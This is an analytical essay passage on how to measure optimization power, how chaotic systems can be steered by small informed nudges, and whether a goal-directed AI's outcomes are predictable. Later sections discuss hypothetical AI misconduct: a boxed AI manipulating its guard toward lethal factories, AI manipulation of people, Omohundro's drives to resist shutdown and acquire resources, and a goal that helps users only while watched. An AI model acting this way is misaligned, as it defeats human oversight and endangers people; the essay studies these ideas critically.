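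The obvious repair is to use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. But these numbers have no natural zero or unit. Doubling them all, or adding ten to each, leaves every choice between gambles the same, so it shouldn't change the measure either. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring utility upward from the worst possible outcome, then scores an outcome by the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2, the best one scores 0.58 bits. Adding an outcome worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening shouldn't affect this score, but it raises it to 1.58 bits. The essay describes the score as falling in such cases, but on its own formula it rises toward Yudkowsky's.

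*Optimisation Measures* turns these worries into a theorem. It asks that a measure should

- change smoothly with the probabilities and utilities;
- stay the same if all utilities are multiplied by a positive number;
- stay the same if a constant is added to them;
- be zero when expected utility hasn't changed;
- be higher for an action with higher expected utility;
- give a random mixture of two actions the average of their scores.

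Only one kind of measure meets all six conditions, and it is expected utility again, shifted so that the baseline scores zero and divided by some chosen unit. For example, one can pick two outcomes x₁ and x₂ to set the unit, and get

(expected utility with the action − expected utility under the baseline) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂))

Such measures exist, so this isn't strictly an impossibility result. The impossibility comes from a seventh, informal condition that the measure should be interesting and provide information that expected utility doesn't.

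Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six criteria, including the one about higher expected utility. Suppose three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default. One action guarantees the outcome worth 3, and another gives an even chance of 0 or 4. The first action has the higher expected utility, 3 rather than 2, but it scores only 0.58 bits, while the second scores 0.79.

One can reject the condition instead of the measure. A commenter pointed out that somebody who wants money might earn more from a menial job than from robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it, and asked why that should mean the robbery takes less optimization. The difficulty of achieving a result and its desirability are different quantities. An argument about risk needs both, but it may be a mistake to want one number for them.

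Scott Garrabrant's proposal, in the same essay, drops the condition about mixtures. It takes the amount of optimization to be the smallest change to the baseline probabilities that would do at least as well. The essay measures the change from p to p′ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

D(p‖p′) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/p′(x))

This measure gives about 0.74 bits for the campaign that raises Alice's chances from 50% to 90%. It gives zero for the apricot breakfast and for any other action that leaves expected utility unchanged, however much else the action changes. A matching term gives negative scores to actions that lower expected utility. Of all these measures, Garrabrant's separates the campaign from the breakfast most clearly.

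### Pressure and power

People often use "optimization power" and "optimization pressure" interchangeably. A later commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested using "power" for what you can observe from outside by looking at results, and "pressure" or "effort" for the amount of searching, which depends on the search method.

The simplest search is to draw n outcomes at random from the baseline and keep the best. Its average score is

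(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / ln 2 bits

A single draw gives 1.44 bits by luck. A thousand draws give about 10.8 bits and a million give about 20.8, so doubling the number of draws adds only about one bit. Better methods gain far more from each try. Finding one particular number among a million takes half a million blind guesses on average, but twenty are enough if somebody tells you after each guess whether to go higher or lower.

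So the same power can come from very different amounts of pressure. A commenter on Armstrong's post compared two tasks: finding the number y that makes x + y equal to z, and finding the combination of true and false values that makes a long logical formula true. If the tasks are set up so that a random answer is equally likely to be right in both, solving either one scores the same number of bits, even though the first is trivial and nobody knows an efficient method for the second in general.

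Another critic objected that exhaustive search would get full marks for mindlessly trying everything. The reply was that this would happen only with unlimited time. A machine that has a year to search and is still searching when the year ends has achieved nothing and scores nothing. The score therefore applies to a program together with its hardware, time and surroundings, not just the program.

Pressure can also fail to produce any power, as when a strong man pushes a locked door. A little pressure can produce a lot of power if the world happens to contain the right button. We can often increase pressure deliberately, for instance by running a search for longer or, as a later section discusses, training a model for longer, but the effect on the world depends on power.

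### A definition without an optimizer

In 2020, Alex Flint proposed defining an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way. This definition doesn't require ranking outcomes or separating the thing that optimizes from the thing it acts on.

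One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by looking for the lowest point of (x² − 2)². At each step it moves x a little way downhill. If each move is 0.05 times the slope, the rule is

x' = x − 0.2x(x² − 2)

From a start of 1, the program's next values are 1.2, 1.334 and 1.393. If someone then overwrites the stored value with 1.7, the program continues with 1.397, 1.411 and 1.413, still approaching 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if a stored value were changed like this. With this step size, the basin of √2 includes every start between 0 and about 2.6, but a start at −1 leads to −√2.

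A building site behaves in the same way. If someone knocks down a wall, the builders rebuild it. But if someone moves a billiard ball while the balls are rolling, they come to rest in a different arrangement, with no tendency to return to the one they would have reached. In Flint's terms, a chaotic consequence occurs when a system amplifies a disturbance that an optimizing system would have corrected.

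Flint describes such systems by how many kinds of disturbance they survive, how clearly one part steers the rest, and whether a tiny change could redirect them to a different target. A ball in a valley is a weak optimizing system because a small fence can stop it from reaching the bottom. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, it will lift the ball over the fence. The robot also adds a weakness, because changing a few bits in its memory could break it or make it carry the ball to the top of the hill.

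A tree is also an optimizing system. It grows toward full size whether it starts as a seed or a sapling, and it continues to do so after losing branches or even its trunk. But it has no separate part that optimizes the rest. Even the DNA doesn't fit that role, because every cell has a copy and altering one copy makes little difference to the tree.

### Bottle caps and black holes

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan asks for a definition of an optimizer that excludes the cap on a water bottle, an example for which he gives Abram Demski at least half of the credit. The cap keeps the water in a tiny fraction of the places it could otherwise be, so it scores very high on a simple count of outcomes. But the cap is just a rigid object, and the optimizer was whoever designed it.

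Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap because the cap doesn't bring back water that has got out. This holds even if the bottle stands in a sealed room and the basin includes water anywhere in the room, which makes the target set smaller than the basin. Water outside the bottle still has no tendency to end up inside. If a special cap let molecules in but not out, water would gradually collect in the bottle and the system would qualify, which seems right, or at least consistent.

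Filan's other example is the liver. A person whose liver fails will stop earning, so a healthy liver makes a high income much more probable, but it would be silly to call the liver an optimizer of income. Flint replies that the person and the economy together are an optimizing system, and that we shouldn't expect to find the part responsible. Filan regards agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works inside. If he is right, no test of outward behaviour will settle the matter. The dispute bears on premise 4, which attributes the optimizing to AI systems, because a larger system that includes their owners and customers might be doing it instead.

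A galaxy with a big black hole in the middle is harder to exclude. If the stars eventually fall in wherever they start, the galaxy is an optimizing system whose target is a bigger black hole. Flint accepts this and concedes that his definition doesn't capture agency. In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail also accepts that systems that simply settle into some set of states are optimizers, and reserves the word "agents" for the more interesting ones.

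Lorenz's convection equations from the previous section also pass Flint's test, even though they are the standard example of chaos. Any blob of starting states shrinks in volume by a factor of more than 800,000 in each unit of the model's time, as it stretches into an ever thinner sheet. From almost any start, and after almost any nudge, the state heads for the same thin set and then wanders around it forever. In the long run, we can reliably predict which set the state will be in, but we can't predict where in the set it will be. So a system can be both chaotic and optimizing in Flint's sense, and whether it concentrates outcomes depends on which kinds of outcome we ask about.

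Some things that seem to be optimizing fail Flint's test. A program can find the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation once, without making a series of improving guesses. The computer still passes through a series of states, but if you overwrite a number halfway through, the answer comes out wrong. The snake's strike fails in the same way. Both would score well on Yudkowsky's measure because they reliably hit small targets, but they pass Flint's test only if we look at a longer stretch of behaviour, such as a snake that misses and strikes again.

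Irrelevant details can also inflate the measure of how small a target set is. Suppose a system is given a thousand extra memory cells that reset to zero at every step. The basin now includes every possible setting of those cells, while the target set includes only one, so the system appears to have gained a thousand bits of optimization without doing anything new. Requiring the simplest description of the system may not solve this, because people may disagree about which description is simplest. Armstrong and Levinstein had the same problem defining impact, and the solution is probably the same, which is to count only the kinds of outcome that people care about and to choose them in advance.

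### The butterfly and the flower

A butterfly optimizes when it flies toward a flower and turns back after a gust blows it off course. Over a few metres, it is a better optimizer than many robots. It does not optimize the weather in Texas, although its wingbeats may affect it.

For Rosenblueth and his co-authors, the difference is that signals from the flower guide the butterfly's wings and signals from the tornado don't. By Yudkowsky's measure, the butterfly reaches flowers far more often than a random flight would, but its effect on tornadoes scores no better than chance under any ranking chosen beforehand. Garrabrant's measure gives that effect a score of almost exactly zero. Flint's definition suggests an experiment we can at least imagine. If we move the flower, the butterfly changes direction, but if we prevent the tornado, the butterfly does nothing to bring it back.

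Each definition therefore applies to a system and a target together, including when the system is an AI. An AI's waste heat stirs the air and its answers delay people by a few seconds, and these effects are as chaotic as a wingbeat's, however intelligent the AI is. A chess engine reaches won positions very reliably, but it concentrates outcomes only on the board. Premise 3 supports a conclusion about catastrophe only if the outcomes an AI concentrates include ones that matter to people, and the AI keeps them concentrated in a world that constantly amplifies small disturbances.

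## What it takes to steer a chaotic system

In his 1985 Gifford Lectures, the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that nobody can control chaotic motion. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* quotes him as saying that a small disturbance leads only to other chaotic motions "and not to any stable and predictable alternative". Dyson thought the mathematician John von Neumann was wrong to hope that small pushes in the right places could control unstable motion. If Dyson was right, premise 3 is doubtful, because a goal-directed system can hardly concentrate outcomes in a small target set if chaos makes the effects of its actions unpredictable.

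Five years later, three researchers at the University of Maryland showed that von Neumann had been closer to the truth.

### Small nudges, well chosen

Like Lorenz's one-line rule, a chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating patterns, all unstable. Left alone, it passes close to each of them from time to time and then drifts away. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) proposed choosing one of these patterns, waiting until the system comes near it, and then making small adjustments that cancel the drift. The adjustments can be tiny because the pattern already exists and the operator only has to keep the system near it.

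The imaginary weather from the section on butterflies, x' = 4x(1 − x), makes a good test case. One of its unstable patterns is x = 0.75, which the rule turns into 0.75 again. Suppose that an operator measures x each day and adds a nudge u to the next value, never larger than 0.01 in either direction:

x' = 4x(1 − x) + u

Write e for the deviation of x from 0.75. Multiplying out gives

e' = −2e − 4e² + u

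Without a nudge, a small deviation e from 0.75 roughly doubles each day and changes sign. If the operator sets the nudge u to 2e, she cancels the doubling and leaves a deviation of only 4e² in size. She can make a large enough nudge whenever x is within 0.005 of 0.75. A deviation of 0.005 shrinks to 0.0001 the next day and 0.00000004 the day after, so she soon needs almost no nudge.

Outside that window she does nothing. An unsteered orbit is in the window about one day in 136. Those days come in runs of about two, so she waits about 270 days on average for the first run. From then on x stays at 0.75. Storms occur only when x is above 0.9, so there are no more storms.

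By Yudkowsky's measure, having x in the window on a day named in advance counts as −log₂ 0.0074, or about 7.1 bits, of optimization. An unsteered orbit that is in the window today has only about an even chance of being there tomorrow, so keeping x there adds about one bit for each further day.

Suppose instead that we apply random nudges of up to the same size, skipping any that would take x below 0 or above 1. Each nudge moves the next value by at most 0.01, which slightly blurs the long-run distribution, and storms still occur on about a fifth of days. Since nudges of up to the same size can eliminate storms or leave them about as frequent as before, the small size of a wingbeat isn't what makes its consequences chaotic.

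The operator measures x before she pushes, can work out what a push will do, and can push again the next day. A butterfly has none of these advantages in steering a distant tornado.

The method doesn't require such a simple rule, or even the equations. Ott and colleagues explain how to find the unstable patterns, and the right adjustments, from a record of a single measured quantity. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists physical systems in which the method has worked, including a magnetoelastic ribbon, a laser, a chemical reaction and a loop of convecting fluid.

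Ott and his co-authors also pointed out that chaos can be an advantage. If a system is in a stable cycle, a small push changes the cycle only slightly, and a big improvement requires rebuilding the system. A chaotic system can follow many different patterns, and an operator can switch it between them with the same tiny pushes.

### Targeting

Waiting 270 days is inefficient because the operator makes no use of sensitive dependence during that time. *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990), by Troy Shinbrot and colleagues, describes how to reach a target state quickly with one small, carefully chosen push.

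In the map, the operator's nudge today can put tomorrow's x anywhere in an interval 0.02 wide. That interval doubles in width each day on average, so after about six more days it covers the whole range. One of the nudges available today therefore leads to the window in about a week. To find that nudge, the operator has to know x, and choose the nudge, to within about 0.0001.

Targeting can greatly shorten the time a chaotic system takes to reach a chosen state. In one case reported in *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), an uncontrolled system would typically take 10¹⁰ units of time to come near the target, while a targeted one took about 10. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the ‘‘butterfly effect’’) to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reported the first experiment to do this with a physical system.

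NASA had already used the same idea to reach a comet. It launched the spacecraft ISEE-3 in 1978 to study the solar wind from near a point between the Earth and the Sun, about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where their gravity lets a spacecraft keep pace with the Earth. The balance there is unstable, so a slight push grows into a large change of course. In 1982 engineers nudged the craft away from this point, and during 1983 they steered it through a series of passes by the Moon. The last pass sent it out of the Earth–Moon system, and in September 1985 the craft, renamed ICE, flew through the tail of the comet Giacobini–Zinner.

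Gravity changed ISEE-3's path far more than its engine did. A random burn of the same size might have taken the spacecraft just as far from its old orbit, but almost certainly not to a comet. The science writer David Darling describes NASA's approach as trial and error, since the mathematics of chaotic control came later. NASA used a more refined version for Genesis, a mission to collect samples of the solar wind. Genesis didn't have enough fuel to return directly to Earth, so NASA sent it home by a long detour around another unstable point.

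### How much information steering takes

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a limit on what an operator can gain by looking at a system before acting on it. They measure uncertainty about the system's state by its entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it would take to find out the state. The limit is

reduction in entropy with feedback ≤ greatest reduction without feedback + I

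where I is the information, in bits, that the operator's measurement provides about the state. So each bit of information buys at most one bit of control beyond what the best blind strategy achieves.

One of their examples amounts to a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and an operator who can only flip it or leave it alone. If she can't see the switch, it remains equally likely to be on or off whatever she does. If she looks, she gains one bit of information and can make sure it is off.

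Blind control can be useful. If the operator had a button that turned the switch off from either position, she wouldn't need to look. Large, crude interventions often work like this. A sea wall, for example, reduces flooding without anyone measuring the waves. Even fairly small blind pushes can sometimes suppress chaos if they continue long enough, but as *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) notes, the operator then can't choose which pattern the system ends up in.

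In the map, nudges of the permitted size cannot stop the stretching. Uncertainty about x grows by one bit a day on average, so the operator needs at least one bit of new information a day to keep that uncertainty from growing. This is a case of the data-rate theorem in control theory, by which an operator can hold an unstable system in place only if she receives information at least as fast as the instability creates uncertainty. Near 0.75, deviations double, so she has to measure x about twice as precisely as she wants to control it. One bit a day is also the rate at which she scores bits of optimization by holding x in the window.

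In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd tested the bound on about 10,000 simulated trajectories of less chaotic versions of the same map. Control came close to the theoretical limit with a sensor that rounded its readings, but was clearly worse with one that added random noise. In one run, they switched the control on at step 50, and the instability returned as soon as they switched it off at step 150.

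The map has only one variable and needs one bit a day, which is less than even a cheap thermometer provides. The requirement adds up over every independent direction in which a system is unstable. A simple model atmosphere with 40 variables has 13 such directions, and the real atmosphere has far more.

### What can go wrong

This kind of steering requires information about the state, but the operator of the map can have that information and still fail in several ways.

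If her reading of x is off by some amount, her nudge and the next day's x are both off by twice that amount. She therefore can't reliably keep x in the window unless her readings are accurate to about 0.0025. Errors in her model of the system matter less. She assumes that deviations double each day, but a nudge of twice the deviation would still work if they grew by any factor between 1 and 3, because the deviation left after each nudge would be smaller than the one before.

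Delay is more serious. If she has only yesterday's reading, no nudge proportional to yesterday's deviation will hold x in place. She can use the rule to calculate today's value from yesterday's, but the calculation doubles any error in the reading, so each day of delay requires a sensor twice as accurate.

Halving the largest nudge the operator can make halves the window and doubles the wait. If the weather also receives random shocks larger than about 0.005, some of them will knock x out of the window, and she will have to wait for it to return. Ott and colleagues saw this in their simulations, where a noisy system stayed near its target for long periods, occasionally broke away, and later came back.

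Someone with a less ambitious goal may need less strength. In one example in *Partial control of chaos* (2018), an operator only wants to keep Lorenz's convection model from falling into an unwanted kind of motion while random shocks of up to 0.08 disturb it. Corrections of up to 0.055 are enough, even though the shocks can be larger. She only has to return the system to some state from which she can do the same after the next shock, so she doesn't have to undo each one.

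### Steering a model atmosphere

So far the operator has had a nearly perfect view of the system. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tested whether ordinary forecasting methods are good enough to steer the system without such a view. They used Lorenz's three convection equations and tried to keep the fluid from reversing direction.

One simulation represented the real weather. The control program estimated that simulation's state to within about 0.3, using observations with errors of about 1.4 in each variable. It then ran three slightly different forecasts. If any of them predicted a reversal within about four turns of the fluid, the program nudged the simulated weather at each of the next seven steps. It chose the direction of the nudges using the difference between a forecast with a reversal and one without.

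The nudges were 0.05 in size, while the uncontrolled fluid moved by almost 1 at each step. With these settings, 39 of 40 runs lasted 8,000 steps, or more than 100 turns, without a reversal. Without nudges, the fluid reverses after 2.3 turns on average. Miyoshi and Sun found random nudges ineffective. Forecasts shorter than about two and a half turns rarely worked, probably because they gave too little warning. Weaker and much stronger nudges also did worse, with only 2 of 40 runs succeeding at a size of 0.02 and 21 at 0.5.

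The earlier argument that a nudge much smaller than an observer's uncertainty can barely change any probabilities was about a single nudge. Here, the successful nudges were several times smaller than the program's error in estimating the state, but there were many of them, each based on recent observations. Many did not immediately prevent the predicted reversal. When Miyoshi and Sun left those out, control by small nudges became much less reliable, which suggests that their effects had been accumulating.

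In *Control Simulation Experiments of Extreme Events with the Lorenz-96 Model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2022) used the 40-variable model atmosphere, whose variables represent weather at points around a circle of latitude. They defined extreme events so that the uncontrolled model had about two a year, then tried to prevent them with chosen nudges over a simulated century. The success rate was close to 100% for various settings. Random nudges left the distribution of weather unchanged and made extreme events no rarer. The experiment with random nudges is close to a direct test of Lorenz's proposal about tornadoes, and comparing it with the first experiment shows how choosing the nudges can make the kind of influence he described systematic.

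In these experiments the control program had the correct equations, an assumption that later work relaxes somewhat. *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026) controls an eight-variable version of the same model with a reservoir computer, a kind of neural network in which only the output layer needs training. After the forces driving the model changed, the network's corrections kept the model close to its original behaviour.

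Nobody has done anything like this with the real atmosphere. Miyoshi and Sun write that we may lack the engineering power to push it hard enough, and warn that any real attempt would need great caution about side effects.

### Chaos as a limit on intelligence

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos limits some abilities no matter how intelligent an agent is, because better measurements extend a forecast only a little. Heninger (2023) calculates in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the disks on the board. An initial error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces.

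AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to a story about an AI that its makers keep in a box. The AI says something to its guard, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories that can kill everyone. The page calls such plans "ridiculous" because something chaotic along the chain will make the rest unpredictable.

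This seems right. In the map, to choose a nudge today that puts x in the window 1,000 days from now, with no further action, the operator would need to know x to about 300 decimal places. If she can instead measure x every day to within 0.002, she can guarantee almost the same result. The total information needed is similar, about one bit per day, but she doesn't need it all on the first day. So whether an AI can keep observing and acting matters for premise 3. An AI that gives one piece of advice and then shuts down can't control the details of what happens far in the future, however clever the advice is.

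Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when the details aren't, although in some systems the statistics change unpredictably too. AI Impacts points out that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, if they adjust what they do daily as new uncertainties grow. Heninger and Johnson don't claim that nobody can steer a society, even if societies are at least as unpredictable as pinball.

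Another way to control a pinball game is to keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board, as good players try to do. A commenter on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* remarked that this is "what 'controlling' usually looks like". Another, replying to *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, wrote that a capable planner would make "plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". For example, a general who doesn't want a battle to depend on the weather can wait until he has three times as many soldiers as the enemy.

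Another way to steer a chaotic system is to damp the chaos or keep correcting for it. A city with erratic rainfall can build a reservoir big enough that the timing of the rain hardly matters. A central bank can't predict most of the events that will push prices up or down over the next ten years, but it can change interest rates every few weeks in response to them. If it does this well, inflation in ten years will probably be near its target. But no amount of intelligence would let the bank choose today what a particular shop will charge for a loaf of bread on a particular morning that year.

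The same distinction applies to persuasion. AI Impacts reports that chaos in networks of neurons typically makes their activity unpredictable in less than a second. It infers that a superintelligence couldn't simulate a person accurately enough to find the exact words that would make them obey, and that people may therefore be harder to manipulate than some accounts suggest. This is a good argument against a script written in advance, but a weaker one against somebody who watches how the listener reacts and adjusts, as a good salesman does. AI Impacts thinks the ceiling on manipulation may be fairly low, but says it hasn't yet made the obvious check of how well the best human brainwashing works.

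According to AI Impacts' summary, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, so people aided by narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligence over the long term. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts accepts that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence but doubts that the benefit falls to nearly nothing, partly because finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system is itself difficult. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also accepts that chaos would limit a superintelligence, but denies that the limits would stop it from outsmarting humanity.

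A bigger obstacle to steering a society may be that people respond to being steered. Weather patterns don't change when a forecaster discovers them, but traders who discover a pattern in a market act on it, and the pattern tends to disappear. Someone who tries to push a society toward a target may also face opponents who watch for these efforts, counteract them and push the society somewhere else.

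## Predicting the end without predicting the steps

In chess, each player tries to thwart the other's plans, yet a spectator who barely knows the rules can often predict the winner before the first move. If something similar holds for AI, people could predict what a system will bring about without being clever enough to predict how.

### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what he expects to see when he believes that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays better chess than an ordinary grandmaster. He can't tell the two players apart by their moves, because his guess for either one's next move would be the best move he could find himself. He expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov, but he has no idea which one.

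Chess ratings contain the same sort of knowledge. A player's Elo rating depends on the results of games and the ratings of the opponents, and the moves don't enter into it at all. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91.

In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive.

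Suppose the route has ten junctions, each with a left and a right turn, and one wrong turn means missing the flight. The passenger doesn't know which turns are correct, so he gives each turn even odds and each of the 1,024 possible sequences the same probability, whether the driver knows the way or tosses a coin at every junction. But the passenger is almost certain to catch his flight if the driver knows the way, and has only one chance in 1,024 if the driver tosses coins.

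A driver who knows the way fits each turn to the streets, turning left where left leads to the airport. A passenger can be confident of this without knowing where those turns are. *Aiming at the Target* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes the same point about chess. If your opponent moved at random, with the same probabilities you would assign to Kasparov's moves, you would forecast each move as you would against Kasparov, but your forecast of the result would be quite different.

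The passenger does need to know that his friend wants to get to the airport, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. An AI's goal is harder to learn than how well it plans or what it knows.

### Pinballs, coins and thermostats

Plenty of things without goals also have predictable ends and unpredictable steps. Commenting on *Belief in Intelligence*, one reader objected that a pinball takes an incalculable path off the bumpers but still ends up in the hole, and asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?" In a later discussion of the essay, another reader noted that anybody can predict that about half of a large number of fair coin tosses will be heads without being able to predict any single toss.

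More than 99.8% of all possible sequences of 1,000 coin tosses have between 450 and 550 heads, so nothing has to steer the coins for that forecast to come true. Predicting that Kasparov will win is different, because a player who made random legal moves against a grandmaster would almost never win.

The pinball is a harder case, because the hole is a small part of the table. But as a commenter replied, someone who knows how likely the ball is to bounce left or right at each bumper can work out from those odds alone that it will reach the hole. The passenger could infer nothing from his odds on each turn about whether he would catch his flight. The driver would also go round a closed road, whereas the ball would come to rest against a plug in the hole.

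Another commenter told Yudkowsky to learn some control theory. Anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, since this depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. On this view, the airport example isn't strange, because the driver and the thermostat both adjust their actions to produce a result, so the result stays the same while the actions vary. I don't think this explanation weakens Yudkowsky's examples. It makes them cases of the feedback that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described in 1943, with more planning.

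Yudkowsky's condition in *Measuring Optimization Power* is that we can predict the narrow result a system will reach despite disturbances, but not the steps it will take. The coins fail because their result isn't narrow, and the pinball fails because even a modest disturbance changes its result. The thermostat meets the condition, although its wiring is so simple that an engineer could easily predict its behavior without referring to a goal.

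### Dennett's intentional stance

Yudkowsky offers this condition as a test of when to take the "intentional stance", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. On the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. On the design stance, we assume it will work as its maker intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. On the intentional stance, we treat it as an agent with beliefs and desires, and work out what it would be rational for it to do given them. One of Dennett's main examples was a chess computer. Its workings are too complicated for the other stances to be much use, but a good player can often predict its reply by looking for the best move.

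This differs slightly from Yudkowsky's Kasparov example. Dennett's good player predicts the move, which requires being able to find good moves. A beginner can't do this, so the intentional stance lets a beginner predict little more than who will win. People facing an AI much more capable than they are would be in the beginner's position.

Dennett and Yudkowsky also differ over how much depends on the observer. Yudkowsky's powerful mind could do without talk of wants. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagines similar minds, Martians who can predict everything people do by calculating the motions of their particles, but he argues that they would still miss something real. In his story, a woman learns by phone that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people and a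 bottle in it. The Martian needs an enormous calculation to make the same prediction, and finds the human's shortcut miraculous.

Dennett seems to have the stronger argument. The husband would have taken another road if his usual one had been closed, and that is true whether or not anyone needs to know it to make a forecast.

### Stockfish and the lottery ticket

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on this kind of prediction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, under the question *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they write that they couldn't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish but could easily predict that it would beat them. They think that, similarly, as AI systems that steer events in the real world get smarter, it becomes harder to predict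 what they will do but easier to predict that they will reach their goals.

In a passage quoted in Lawfare's review, Yudkowsky and Soares say they will describe a program like Stockfish as "wanting" to win when it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning. This is essentially the intentional stance, and it means the forecast does not depend on whether a machine has real desires.

The book's introduction gives two more examples, which Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, picks out as one of its best passages. You will almost certainly not win the lottery, even though nobody knows which numbers you will choose or which will come up. An ice cube dropped into hot water will have melted ten minutes later, but nobody can say where each of its molecules will be.

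These predictions, like the one about the coins, rest on a count of the possible outcomes. The prediction that Stockfish will win rests on its goal. The argument for catastrophe needs both kinds of prediction. It uses Stockfish as the model for the claim that a capable AI will reach its target, and the lottery ticket for the claim that the target probably won't be one that people would like. But the lottery forecast is safe only because the rules of the lottery fix the odds, and nobody has published the odds for the goals that AI training produces.

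The Stockfish comparison has its own weaknesses. In titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the author describes ten games against Stockfish in which the program started without its queen. The author lost only one. So the forecast that the better player will win also depends on what each side starts with, and people start with nearly all the world's money, factories and weapons. (Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will reply well, so a program designed to exploit weak players would presumably do better from the same position.)

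A commenter on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* wrote that acting in the real world means trying to control chaos, so greater intelligence shows only on average over a long time and might not matter in a single contest, such as a struggle for world domination. Whether this is right depends on how many separate decisions the contest contains. A player with a 55% chance of winning each round has about an 84% chance of winning a match of 101 rounds. A struggle for control of the world would probably contain many such decisions, unless one early accident settled it.

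A more basic problem is that the forecast about Kasparov rests on his record of winning, which most people know about even though they know almost nothing about how he wins. There is no record of games between humanity and a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares instead argue that skill at steering carries over from chess to the world.

Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, looks at forecasters' track record. Yudkowsky and Soares list catastrophic risks that people played down, such as leaded petrol and Chornobyl. Shariatmadari replies that history is also full of predicted catastrophes that never happened, from Malthus's overpopulation to Y2K. He adds that Yudkowsky himself once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

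By the book's own standard, Yudkowsky shouldn't have named that date. In a passage that *Book Review* quotes, he and Soares say it is relatively easy to predict that someone will eventually build what physics allows, but much harder to predict when. That difficulty explains why the date was wrong, but not why he was so confident in it. Shariatmadari concedes that a person can be an overconfident "serial doom-monger" and still be right.

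### When nobody knows the goal

All the forecasts about chess assume that the forecaster knows what the player wants. In *Aiming at the Target*, Yudkowsky points out that if he doesn't know which side Kasparov is playing, he can't predict whether White or Black will win. He still knows that the outcome will be lopsided, so this isn't the same as predicting a draw.

We are mostly in that position with AI. Developers choose what to train a system on, but they can't directly see what goals it ends up with, if any.

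One remedy is to infer the goal from behaviour. A commenter in a later discussion of *Aiming at the Target* suggested watching a process act on many different systems and, each time, keeping only the goals that its effect would serve. Eventually a narrow target may remain, which would let an observer predict the process's effect on a new system without knowing how the process will achieve it. If each observation rules out half of the remaining candidates, twenty observations reduce a million candidates to about one. But however many observations there are, they can't distinguish between two goals that would lead to the same behaviour in every observed case, such as "help the user" and "help the user while people are checking".

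The other remedy is to predict something that doesn't depend on the goal. Someone who doesn't know which side Kasparov is playing can still predict that he won't give away his queen for nothing. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery in space with flexible cables that superconduct at high temperatures. We could recognise that the cables carry electricity extremely well without knowing what the aliens wanted it for.

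Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, applied this idea to AI. He argued that even a robot built only to play chess would try to acquire resources and resist being switched off, unless its designers took special care. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them. One is a tendency to improve oneself. Omohundro suggested that if designers tried to block this by giving a system a revulsion against altering its own machine code, it might hire someone else to do what it wants, or build a new layer of software on top of the machine code and alter that instead.

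The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012 as *instrumental convergence*, the claim that the same intermediate aims are useful for many different final goals. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

If instrumental convergence is true, a forecaster can predict the kind of effects an AI will have without knowing its goal. They can expect the AI to end up with more resources and options than it would otherwise have had, even if they can't predict what it will achieve. The premise that a goal-directed system concentrates outcomes in a target set is therefore useful even when the forecaster can't name the target.

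### Counting goals

The best-known mathematical support for instrumental convergence is a theorem in Alexander Turner and colleagues' 2021 paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

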